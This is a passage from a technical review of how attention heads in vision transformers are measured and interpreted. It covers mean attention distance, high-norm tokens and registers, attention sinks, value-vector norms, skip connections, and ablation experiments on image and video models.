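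$$E = -\frac{1}{N \ln N}\sum_i\sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\ln \tilde A_{ij} .$$

| Head | Mean distance | Offset | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 117 | 86 | 1 |
| Every query to the patch in row 3, column 4 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| Half to own patch, half spread evenly | 58 | 43 | 0.63 |
| Ring of eight patches | 58 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Four bordering patches | 16 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Patch directly to the left | 16 | 16 | 0 |

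Distances and offsets are in pixels, and the last three rows describe queries away from the edge of the image.

Attention spread evenly over the image has a large offset because its centre of mass is the middle of the image for every query. A large offset therefore doesn't prove that a head attends in a particular direction. Even together, the three scores can't fully replace looking at the attention maps, because they are the same for a head that attends to the patch on the left and one that attends to the patch above.

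### Why distance does not measure size

A head's offset can never exceed its mean attention distance. Because the weights of each query sum to 1, the shift from the query to its centre of mass is a weighted average of the shifts to the individual patches, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert \mathbf{c}_i - \mathbf{p}_i \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}(\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i) \Big\rVert \le \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i \rVert .$$

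The right-hand side is the query's mean distance in patch widths. The inequality still holds after averaging over queries and images. The two sides are equal when all attended patches lie in the same direction from the query, as with the patch on the left.

This rules out one published interpretation. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT-B that treats every pixel as a token. They read mean attention distance as the size of the area a head draws from. They found large offsets in the model's first layer, and concluded that attention there went to regions far from the query even though the mean distance could be small. But attention to a region far from the query produces a large mean distance, however small the region is. If a head attends to a single pixel 20 columns away, its mean distance is 20 pixels.

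The plots by Nguyen and colleagues sort the heads separately for each measure, so a given position on the two curves may belong to different heads. The inequality still holds between the sorted curves. If every head's offset is at most its distance, then the third-shortest offset is at most the third-shortest distance, and the same is true at every other position. Large offsets in the first layer therefore mean that the layer also has heads with long distances. An offset curve that rises above the distance curve would suggest a difference in units or in the treatment of the CLS token, so the inequality is a useful test of one's own code.

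The size of the attended area is a separate quantity, the spread of attention around its centre of mass. With squared distances, the two parts add up exactly:

$$\sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\lVert \mathbf{p}_j-\mathbf{p}_i\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{c}_i-\mathbf{p}_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\lVert \mathbf{p}_j-\mathbf{c}_i\rVert^2 .$$

The sum comes entirely from the shift when the head attends to the patch on the left, and entirely from the spread when it attends to the four bordering patches. The spread is therefore the term to report when describing how large an area a head covers.

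### Four types of local head

Trained models contain heads that attend differently but cannot be distinguished by mean attention distance alone. Walmer and colleagues revealed them with aligned attention maps. They took the map of every query patch in 5,000 images, shifted each map to put its query in the centre, and averaged the results. If a head always attends to the patch immediately left of the query, its aligned map shows a single bright spot just left of the centre. Averaging the maps without shifting them would blur that spot across the image, because each query has a different patch to its left.

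The aligned maps showed four types of local head:

- **Strict** heads attend almost entirely to the query's own patch.
- **Soft** heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around it.
- **Axial** heads attend to a neighbourhood stretched along the row, the column or both.
- **Offset** heads attend to a point or small region a fixed step away, usually vertically or horizontally.

All 20 models in the study had offset heads, and some of the larger ones had diagonal offsets. In models trained with labels, captions or altered views, these heads typically occurred only in the first three to six layers, but in MAE and BEiT they also occurred in deeper layers.

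Walmer and colleagues argue that vision transformers need offset heads to detect spatial arrangement. A convolution has a separate weight for each neighbouring position, so it can easily respond to one feature directly to the left of another. A soft head can detect that a feature is nearby, but its symmetrical pattern doesn't distinguish left from right, so that takes an offset head. Cordonnier and colleagues' proof that attention can imitate a convolution also relies on offset heads.

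This is a plausible inference from the pattern, since a fixed offset that recurs under six training methods is unlikely to be an accident. But finding such heads in every model doesn't show that any model needs them, and the aligned maps don't show what happens without them. An offset head also only delivers the neighbour's vector. Some later step, such as the MLP, must still combine that vector with the query's own features before the model has detected an arrangement.

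A soft head may also carry information about direction even if its attention weights are symmetrical. The original vision transformer adds a position embedding to every token, so the values that the head averages can include information about where each neighbour lies. Whether trained models use this information is an open question.

### Repeated patches, high-norm tokens and registers

Alignment is less helpful for global heads, many of which attend to particular patches wherever the query is. The clearest examples are in the middle and late layers of supervised models and CLIP, where some heads concentrate on the same few patches. Walmer and colleagues call these attention patterns "sparse repeating patterns" because they recur across heads and layers. The patterns occur in the attention of both the CLS token and the patch tokens, and they remain visible in CLS attention maps averaged over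 5,000 images.

Walmer and colleagues suggest that the scene analysis is complete by these layers, which compute the final decision. The patterns were weaker in models with 32-pixel patches, so they suspected that the stronger patterns in the other models were a sign of overfitting. Neither idea explains why the attention goes to a few seemingly arbitrary patches.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation based on the tokens themselves. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, about 2% of the patch tokens ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These are called high-norm tokens, because a vector's norm is its length. They separated from the others around layer 15 and lay mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

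Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what information each kind held:

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft type | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

High-norm tokens held less information about their own patch and, on most of the classification tasks, much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process global information.

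To fix this, they added a few learned tokens with no position in the image, called registers, and discarded them after the last layer. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the registers had large norms instead. In a model with one register, a classifier using that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches in the same kind of model without a register. Adding registers also cleaned up the attention maps and slightly improved the labelling of image regions.

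These tokens probably account for many of the sparse repeating patterns, since Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in both supervised models and models trained on captions. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and confirmed that high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 favour redundant patches. They also found high-norm tokens in smaller models such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, although Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. But in DINOv2-L, they found patches that dominated the attention map without having an unusual norm, so a patch should not be classed as a high-norm token based on attention alone, without measuring its norm.

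Later work also suggests that tokens with large norms don't always store global information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced these tokens to a sparse set of neurons and imitated registers in trained models by editing those neurons' activations. In image generators that work directly on pixels, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the registers with the highest norms could be used to identify the image's class with only about 2% accuracy, while some others reached about 90%.

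Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, associate high-norm patches with texture and background. They decomposed the layer 8 tokens of small DINOv2 models into features and removed the five most active ones. The similarity of the models' representations to the originals fell by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for high-norm patches.

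There are two reasons to be careful with this contrast. First, removing the five least active register features caused almost the same drop, 47.05%, so the damage doesn't depend on what the features represent. Second, Varma and colleagues defined high-norm patches as the top 2.37% by norm, which every model has. Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in the small DINOv2, so the selected tokens may have been fairly ordinary.

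### The same pattern with two uses

An attention sink is a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention from many queries. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sink can serve at least two purposes. The softmax forces every query to distribute all its attention, even when the head has no useful output to add. The query can then attend to a sink whose value vector is close to zero, which makes the head's output close to zero as well. If the sink's value vector instead has a normal length, the head sends nearly the same vector to every token. The attention maps look alike in both cases.

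Both kinds of sink occurred in the largest DINOv2 model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers mostly had value vectors of normal length and broadcast a shared update. Setting the near-zero value vectors to exactly zero hardly affected the final patch tokens, but removing the broadcasting sinks' contribution did change them. Darcet and colleagues had noticed something similar in OpenCLIP, where high-norm patches stood out in the queries and keys but not in the values.

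Sinks can make a head look global when everything specific to a patch comes from nearby. Suppose that every query gives 70% of its attention to a sink in the corner of the image and spreads the other 30% over the 3 by 3 block around itself. The mean distance is

$$0.7 \times 161 + 0.3 \times 17 \approx 118 \text{ pixels},$$

slightly above the uniform baseline. If the sink's value is near zero, the head gathers information only from the neighbourhood. If it isn't, the head adds one shared vector to every patch and still takes the rest from the neighbourhood. The corner is an extreme case, but high-norm tokens do tend to lie near the border of the image, where they lengthen the average most.

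The location of sinks can also change with depth. In two DINOv2 models and an OpenCLIP model, Fesser and colleagues found that the CLS token was the main sink in the early layers and patches were the main sinks in the deeper ones. The distance calculation excludes attention to the CLS token, which has no position in the image, but includes attention to patches. Part of the rise in attention distance with depth could therefore come from sinks moving from the CLS token to patches, even if no head gathers more information from across the image.

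Registers reverse this effect. Fesser and colleagues report that registers take over most of the attention that patch and CLS sinks would otherwise receive, and that both uses of sinks persist. Since registers have no position, the distance calculation drops them too. Two models could therefore use sinks in the same way but have different attention distances because only one has registers. Reporting the share of attention that goes to all tokens without a position would reveal this.

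### Late heads that ignore the query

In models trained on altered views of an image, attention in the late layers often goes to the main object, but it hardly depends on which patch is the query. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues compared attention maps for two distant query patches in MoCo v3. In the late layers, the maps were almost identical across both queries and heads, and mostly followed the outline of the object. In SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden patches, the maps for the two queries remained different.

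They measured this with normalised mutual information, which indicates how much a query's position reveals about where its attention goes:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}} .$$

Here $q$ is a query patch chosen uniformly at random, and $k$ is a patch drawn according to that query's attention weights. $H$ is entropy, and $I$ is the mutual information between $q$ and $k$, which equals the entropy of the average attention map minus the average entropy of the individual queries' maps. The score is 0 if all queries have the same map, because these two entropies are then equal, and 1 if every query attends only to itself. The artificial head that gives half its attention to its own patch and spreads the rest evenly scores 0.37.

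The late layers of MoCo v3 scored far lower than those of SimMIM. DINO behaved like MoCo v3, and MAE and BEiT like SimMIM. The problem remained in larger models, since doubling the number of heads increased the variety of head outputs in SimMIM but hardly changed it in MoCo v3.

Such a head necessarily has a long attention distance. If all queries share the weights $a_j$, then

$$D = \sum_j a_j\, m_j ,$$

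where $m_j$ is the average distance from all the patches in the grid to patch $j$. Every head that ignores the query must therefore score within the same range of 86 to 161 pixels as a head that attends to one fixed patch. That is at least 74% of the baseline, whether the head attends to a bird, to one patch of sky or to everything equally. Its exact score depends largely on where the object lies in the picture. "All the late heads are global" is thus what a plot of distances would show if late attention had simply stopped depending on the query.

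A head with query-independent attention also can't help distinguish the patches within an image. When every row of weights is the same, the output $o_i = \sum_j a_j v_j$ is the same for every patch, so the head adds the same vector to all of them. Park, Kim and colleagues observed this in the last layer of MoCo v3, where attention shifted all the patch tokens of an image by nearly the same amount. The shift differed between images and moved the tokens of different images further apart, which makes the images easier to classify.

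Some early attention may depend on neither the image nor the query. *Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) found that certain fixed regions receive high attention in the first layer for all images. The effect was strong in SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and weaker in ViT-B/16 and DeiT. Because the study averaged attention over queries and heads, its results don't identify which heads are responsible.

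### How much late attention gathers from across the image

In some models, late global attention does combine content from across the image. A MoCo v3 head that averages over an object mixes patches from different parts of the image, and the result helps to tell images apart, but every patch receives the same summary. A global head is usually described as one in which each patch attends to the distant patches relevant to it. That requires attention that is both long-range and dependent on the query, and a mean attention distance near the baseline is not evidence that attention depends on the query.

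Broadcasting sinks are harder to classify. The head takes its shared vector from one patch, so it gathers nothing from across the image at that step. But if the patch is one of the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues studied, it may already contain information that earlier layers collected from across the image. The plot would then show the long-range gathering at a later layer than the one where it happened.

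Where attention goes may also depend on model size. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, measured how much of the CLS token's last-layer attention fell inside a box around the main object. On photographs of birds, the share was 76.7% for the smallest DINOv3 they tested and 57.7% for one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models located objects better in earlier layers than in the last. These figures describe only the CLS token, which mean attention distance leaves out, but they give another reason not to assume that a large model's late attention goes to the most informative patches.

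Three additions to the usual plot would show how much of a late head's range depends on the query:

1. The share of attention that goes to the most attended patch, which reveals sinks.
2. The mean distance after removing sink patches and rescaling the rows.
3. The normalised mutual information of the remaining weights.

If a head still has a long distance and a high mutual information score after this treatment, it attends to different distant patches for different queries. If the distance drops sharply, the head was global only because of its sinks. If the distance stays long but the mutual information is close to zero, the head gives every patch the same mixture. All three measures use only attention weights, so they don't show how much of the attended content survives in the tokens.

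## Checking whether attended information reaches the representation

A head can have a long mean attention distance and still add almost nothing from distant tokens. Checking this requires measuring the lengths of the vectors that the head mixes and the size of its output relative to the token vector it is added to.

### Correcting the weights for vector length

An attention head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} f_j$ to token $i$, where $f_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's block of the output matrix has mapped it to the dimension of a token. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the contribution of token $j$ by the norm of its term, $A_{ij}\lVert f_j\rVert$, instead of by the attention weight $A_{ij}$ alone.

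Suppose that a query attends to only two patches, one next to it and one on the other side of the image:

| Attended patch | Distance | Attention weight | Length of $f_j$ | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 16 pixels | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Far | 160 pixels | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |

The mean distance is 131 pixels when weighted by attention alone, above the uniform baseline of 116.5 pixels for a 14 by 14 grid. It is 57 pixels, about half the baseline, when weighted by attention times vector length. The same substitution can be made for a whole head by multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector, rescaling every row to sum to 1, and computing the mean distance as before.

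In BERT, a language model, the correction makes a large difference. Separator tokens receive very large attention weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that they contribute little because their vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

Length is still not the whole story, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by projecting each term onto the head's output $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}f_j$:

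$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, f_j) .$$

These contributions sum to 100% for each query. If the two vectors in the example are at right angles, the near patch contributes 86% and the far patch 14%, and the distance falls to 36 pixels. If they point in opposite directions, the contributions are 167% and −67%, and the formula gives a distance of −80 pixels. A distance based on contributions must therefore use their absolute values, or separate averages for the tokens that reinforce the output and those that oppose it.

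Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested several rankings of tokens by removing the tokens at the top or bottom of each ranking from four language models. Ranking by contribution predicted the damage best and ranking by raw attention weight predicted it worst. Direction mattered more than length. They left sink tokens out of the removals, so discounting sinks doesn't fully explain the result.

### Vector lengths in vision transformers

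Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found that one head in the last layer of a ViT-S/16 trained on ImageNet gave most of its attention to a few uninformative patches, for example in the background. Those patches had distinctly shorter value vectors than the rest, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues interpret this as a way for the head to leave tokens nearly unchanged, the same use that Fesser and colleagues describe for sinks with near-zero values.

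Correcting attention weights for the lengths of the value vectors doesn't always matter much. Fayyaz, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers*, used the CLS token's attention to decide which patches a DeiT-S could drop at its third layer. Multiplying the weights by these lengths improved accuracy by only about 0.2%. This suggests that the lengths rarely changed which patches were worth keeping at that depth, but the late layers, where sinks are common, could be different.

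Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, corrected for both length and direction in heat maps that explain a vision transformer's predictions. Maps based on attention weights alone often highlighted the background, while the corrected maps followed the objects more closely and did better in tests that removed parts of the input. But the method combines information across heads and layers, so it can't give a corrected distance for each head.

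Models also differ in how much information their sinks pass on. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the question to the image in models that answer questions about images. In four models whose layers attend to the whole prompt, a few image tokens drew a large share of this attention but passed on almost nothing. Preventing these tokens from drawing that attention changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. In the Gemma-4 models, most layers attend only within a sliding window, and the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size that dominated the output of those layers. Mean attention distance is not defined for these text-to-image weights, but the results show why the lengths of value vectors need checking in each model.

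### Does changing the weights change the answer?

A dispute from language research raises a further problem for attention distance. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models that read a sentence with a recurrent network and then take an attention-weighted average of the network's outputs. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

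One cause of the weak correlation also affects vision transformers. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word already contains information about its neighbours. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed every word separately, the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 on film reviews. In a vision transformer, each patch token contains information only from its own patch before the first attention layer. After that, a distant token may carry information from next to the query, and a neighbouring token may carry information from across the image. Attention distance measures how far apart two tokens are in the grid, which isn't necessarily how far the information has travelled.

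Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that learned attention weights can be meaningful even if other weights would also work. The model learned its weights together with its other parameters, while Jain and Wallace changed them separately for each example. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed two tests that are more informative. The first trains a model with equal attention weights to see whether the task requires learned attention. On two news datasets, it hardly did. The second gives the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, this simpler model had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the learned weights contained useful information.

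In a similar experiment with images, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) transferred only the attention patterns of a pre-trained vision transformer to a new one, which had to learn its own features. The new model performed about as well on later tasks as one given all the pre-trained weights, though it did worse when the test images differed from the training images. Attention patterns can therefore account for much of the benefit of pre-training.

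However, the same patterns don't work in every network. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) repeated the test with 20 pre-trained models from 11 families. Transfer worked for seven families and failed for four, with results up to 5.1% below those of a model trained from scratch without transfer. In the failed cases, the new model could match the original model's attention patterns but couldn't make good use of them, because its architecture was different. Two networks with the same attention maps have the same attention distances, so this is direct evidence that a head's spatial pattern doesn't determine its function.

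### How much attention changes a token

A head's output may also be small compared with the token to which the layer adds it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated what share of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. In BERT-base, the estimate fell sharply once they included the skip connection:

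| What the estimate includes | Share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| The above and the skip connection | 22.3% |
| The above and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

The exact numbers don't carry over to vision transformers, which differ in their training and normalise tokens before attention instead of after the addition. But the skip connection is the same, and Raghu and colleagues measured its influence in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. For each token they computed

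$$R = \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert b(z)\rVert} ,$$

where $z$ is the vector that the skip connection carries past an operation and $b(z)$ is the output that attention or the MLP adds to it. If the two are at right angles, a ratio of 1 means that the addition turns the token's vector by 45 degrees. A ratio of 5 means a turn of 11 degrees.

The ratio changed with depth in opposite directions for the CLS token and the patch tokens. In the first half of the network, the skip connection carried the CLS token forward largely unchanged, while attention and the MLPs contributed heavily to the patch tokens. In the second half, the patch tokens changed little and the CLS token changed a lot.

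This matters for the claim that all heads in the higher layers are global. Mean attention distance leaves out the CLS token, so in the higher layers it describes only updates to the tokens that change least.

The problem is more severe in the last layer. If a model classifies from the CLS token, that layer's outputs for patch queries go only into the final patch tokens, which the classifier never uses. Where those queries attend has no effect on the predicted class, and the classification loss doesn't directly train it. The standard models of Raghu and colleagues classify this way, and the last layer is one of the two higher layers in their plots. The plots correctly show where its heads attend, but they include attention from patch queries that can't affect the prediction.

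Each layer adds to the vector that the skip connection carries, so the vector can grow with depth and make later updates look smaller in the ratio even if their size stays the same. This growth can't explain the whole pattern, because the ratio for the CLS token fell. A small update can also matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The ratio covers all the heads of a layer together, so it doesn't show whether any single head is influential.

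Raghu and colleagues also trained models without the skip connections in one layer. When that layer was in the middle of the network, accuracy fell by 4%, and the representations before and after it were no longer similar. The skip connections therefore produce much of the similarity between lower and higher layers. The experiment doesn't show how much the heads contribute, since each model learned from the start to work without those connections.

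### Effective receptive fields before and after the skip connection

The effective receptive field traces a token's information back to the image's pixels rather than to other tokens, which already contain information from elsewhere. Raghu and colleagues took the token at the centre of the grid and calculated how strongly its vector would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They averaged the size of the response over all the numbers in the vector and over 32 images.

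The lower layers of vision transformers had larger receptive fields than those of a ResNet when measured after the skip connection. The vision transformers' receptive fields became much more global about halfway through the network, while the ResNet's grew gradually. The vision transformer's token still depended strongly on its own patch.

This dependence on the centre patch was far weaker when measured on the output of attention, before the skip connection. In the later layers of ViT-B/32, attention drew on the whole image, and the centre patch did not dominate. The skip connection then added back a vector that depended heavily on that patch. So late attention does draw on the whole image, as the distances suggest, but each patch token still depends strongly on its own patch.

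Raghu and colleagues found support for this when they used CKA to compare each token in the last layer with every patch of the input image. Tokens were most similar to the patch at their own position, although edge tokens also resembled other edge patches.

How much global information a patch token needs depends on how the model produces its answer. In a ViT-B/32 that classifies from the CLS token, simple classifiers trained on single patch tokens did very poorly. In a version that averages the patch tokens instead, these classifiers became much better towards the last layer. The second model must put class information into its patch tokens because it has nowhere else to collect it.

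The growth of receptive fields with depth also comes from training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) used a similar gradient method and found that receptive fields broadened from layer to layer in a trained vision transformer but stayed about the same in an untrained one. Fan and colleagues found the same contrast for attention distance. The two measures show the same broad trend, even though attention distance does not capture how strongly the skip connection preserves a token's own patch.

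### First-layer heads compared with a ResNet

The outputs of local and global heads differ in content. Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare the outputs of groups of heads in the first layer of a vision transformer, ranging from the most local to the most global, with the lower layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as the group's mean attention distance grew.

This is better evidence about the heads' function than a plot of distances, because it compares their outputs. It supports the idea, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues had inferred from hybrid models, that local heads in the first layer compute something like the early features of a CNN.

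Raghu and colleagues selected some of an unchanged model's outputs and compared them with another model's. They call this an "interventional test", but they didn't intervene on the network. The comparison shows that local and global heads produce different outputs, but the later layers might use both in the same way, or use only one of them.

CKA also ignores the overall size of the outputs. If a group of heads produced ResNet-like features at a hundredth of their usual size, its score would be the same, although it would hardly change the tokens. The attention weights alone should also cause some fall in similarity, because the lower layers of a ResNet respond to small regions, and a head that averages over the whole image loses the detail in those regions. The result would be better evidence about learning if the similarity remained higher than for artificial heads with the same attention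 weights but random value matrices.

### Sensitivity to the arrangement of an image

If a long attention distance meant that a head captured global structure, heads with longer distances should respond more when the parts of an image are rearranged. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured this response for individual heads in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, a study of Gestalt organisation (the tendency to see separate parts as a coherent whole).

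Each trial of their test, DiSRT, uses three images. One is a photograph, and the other two are synthetic versions that keep its local textures but scramble their arrangement. For each image $i$, the test calculates the average cosine distance between its features $F_i$ and those of the other two:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(1-\frac{F_i\cdot F_j}{\lVert F_i\rVert\,\lVert F_j\rVert}\right) .$$

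The model's choice is the image with the largest $D_i$, and it is correct if that image is the photograph. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues scored a head by using its output as the features.

In supervised vision transformers of three sizes, the scores first rose with depth, reached almost 100% fairly early and then declined. The decline covers the layers where Walmer and colleagues found that attention distance increases. Models trained in other ways don't show a simple match between the two measures either:

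| Training | Attention distance in the later layers | Sensitivity to arrangement in the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | Rises until all heads are global | Falls |
| Captions (CLIP) | Rises until all heads are global | Falls in the last few layers |
| Hidden patches (MAE) | Stays lower, with local and global heads | Stays nearly steady |

MAE stays sensitive to the arrangement of the image even though it keeps local heads in its last layers, while the supervised models become less sensitive as their heads become uniformly global. One possible reason is that a classifier can often recognise an object from its parts, so training on labels does little to make the later layers preserve how the parts fit together. Late heads that give every patch the same summary would also tend to lose the arrangement, whatever their attention distance.

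The comparison is limited because the two studies used different trained models and neither reported both measures for the same heads. The near-perfect scores of early heads also may not show that they recognise global structure, because a head could pick out the photograph by other cues. The synthetic images start as random noise and go through a limited number of optimisation steps, so leftover noise or other local flaws could make them resemble each other. If early heads respond to such flaws and later heads do not, the score would fall with depth even without a fall in sensitivity to arrangement.

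Control images that are equally noisy but keep their arrangement intact would test this explanation. Plotting each head's score against its attention distance, separately for each layer, would then show whether the more global heads in a layer are also more sensitive.

Even a clear correlation would not show that long-range attention is necessary for this ability. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without attention heads, also scored highly after training to fill in hidden parts of images. After further training on class labels, its score dropped to 69.8, and keeping only the strongest activations in some layers raised it to 94.6. A network can therefore become sensitive to the arrangement of a whole image by combining local operations over many layers.

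## Intervening on heads chosen by distance

The most direct way to test long-range attention is to forbid it. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, took trained vision transformers and, at test time, masked the attention between patches more than a chosen distance apart. A masked patch drops out of the softmax, so the query spreads its attention over the patches that remain. Accuracy fell gradually as the permitted distance shrank. (They published curves, without exact accuracies.)

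The gradual decline doesn't show that the models could do without distant information, because information could still travel across the image over several layers. With a limit of two patches per layer, it can cross a 14 by 14 grid in seven layers. The masks also didn't restrict attention to or from the CLS token, so the CLS token could collect content from any patch in one layer and pass it to any other patch in the next. This route carries limited information, since each head gives the CLS token a single mixture of the whole image, but it may be enough for a summary.

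Masking also disturbs the attention that remains. A head that attends evenly to the whole grid then averages only a neighbourhood, and later layers receive an output unlike any they received in training. As a control, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a random mask that blocks the same number of pairs. This helps to separate the disturbance from the loss of distant content.

They also removed all attention between patches in some layers, which reduced accuracy only slightly in the last layers but a lot in the first. The drop in the last layers is small partly because of the architecture, since patch queries in the last layer can't affect the prediction of a model that classifies from the CLS token. Even so, the models classified images almost as well without attention between patches in these layers, which distance plots show as uniformly global. The large drop in the first layers shows that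 mixing patches matters at the start of the network, but it doesn't show that local heads in particular matter, because the removal disabled short-range and long-range heads alike.

A small drop in ImageNet accuracy is weak evidence that a group of heads has no role, because much of the task needs no communication between patches. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) compares an ordinary vision transformer with one that has no attention blocks, in which every patch contributes to the class scores independently. The first reached 78.2% accuracy and the second 69.2%, averaged over three random seeds. A model that has learned to use attention would probably lose more than 9 points if someone switched it off. The study also penalized the information that attention carries during training, and found that about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches was enough to raise accuracy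 by one or two points.

### Ablating the most local heads of a video model

Yang and colleagues selected heads by attention distance and ablated them as a group. They studied four video transformers, each with 384 heads (24 layers of 16). The most detailed results are for V-JEPA, which learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of videos. Each token stands for one patch over a short stretch of time, so each head has both a spatial and a temporal distance.

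To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over all training videos and token positions. This removes the part of the output that varies with the video or position and keeps the constant part. They then averaged the model's final tokens into one vector per video, trained a new linear classifier on those vectors and measured its accuracy. The main task had ten classes of actions with objects, such as folding, throwing and pouring.

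For comparison, they also ranked the heads by importance. They ablated a random quarter of the heads in each of 3,000 trials and defined a head's importance as the average loss of accuracy over the trials in which it was ablated. The table compares the 96 heads with the shortest spatial distances and the 96 most important heads. Losses are in percentage points on the action task. The last two columns concern a partial repair described below.

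| Ablated heads | Loss | Share of loss recovered with fixed kernels | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most spatially local quarter | 43.6 | 56% | about 19 |
| Most important quarter | 34.3 | 27% | about 25 |

Intervening on the local heads did more damage than intervening on the heads ranked most important by the damage each causes. If anything, the comparison favoured the importance ranking. That ranking apparently came from the same test videos used to measure the final loss, so chance features of those videos helped to pick its top heads, while the distance ranking used no accuracy measurements.

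Redundancy could explain why a ranking of single heads misses this. Suppose four local heads do the same job and any one of them is enough. A random trial that ablates one of the four also ablates the other three only about 1.5% of the time, so all four look unimportant. Ablating every local head at once leaves no head to do the job.

The two rankings overlap weakly. Heads with shorter spatial distances tended to be more important in all four models. In V-JEPA, however, Yang and colleagues found little correspondence when they divided the heads into quarters by distance and by importance. They also tried to predict importance from ten properties of a head, including its distances, its depth and the size of its output. The best predictions for V-JEPA had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with measured importance. In the other models, spatial distance was the most useful property, but the correlation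 never exceeded about 0.42.

The size of a head's effect on the tokens right after attention was almost unrelated to the head's importance, with a correlation of magnitude 0.05. The correlation was 0.21 after the same layer's MLP had processed the change. A head with a small output can therefore matter, which limits what checking vector lengths can rule out.

Global heads also contributed, since removing V-JEPA's heads starting with the most global did more harm than removing them starting with the least important. This is a weak test, because the model could lose about half its heads in order from the least important with little effect on any of four tasks. In V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, ablating the most local quarter of heads reduced accuracy on actions more than ablating the most important quarter. In VideoMAE the two losses were similar.

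### Replacing attention with a fixed kernel

Ablation removes a head's spatial pattern and its content together. Yang and colleagues went on to restore only the pattern. They averaged each ablated head's attention matrix over the training videos to get $\bar A$, and then averaged again over all pairs of tokens with the same offset:

$$K(\delta) = \frac{1}{|P_\delta|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_\delta} \bar A_{ij} .$$

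Here $\delta$ is an offset in time, rows and columns, and $P_\delta$ is the set of query and key pairs that lie $\delta$ apart. They rescaled $K$ so that each query's weights sum to 1, then used it in place of the head's own attention. The head still averaged the current video's value vectors, but with weights that no longer depended on the video, much as a convolution applies the same weights everywhere.

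The kernels recovered 56% of the loss for the spatially local heads, 27% for the important ones, and 75% for the quarter of heads with the shortest temporal distances. With kernels in place, accuracy fell by about 19 points for the local set and about 25 for the important set. Much of what the local heads contribute therefore needs only a stable set of offsets, while the important heads depend more on attention that changes with the input.

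The spatial pattern is therefore enough to produce a large share of the local heads' contribution. This is stronger evidence of a functional role than ablation alone, because it shows which property of the heads is responsible.

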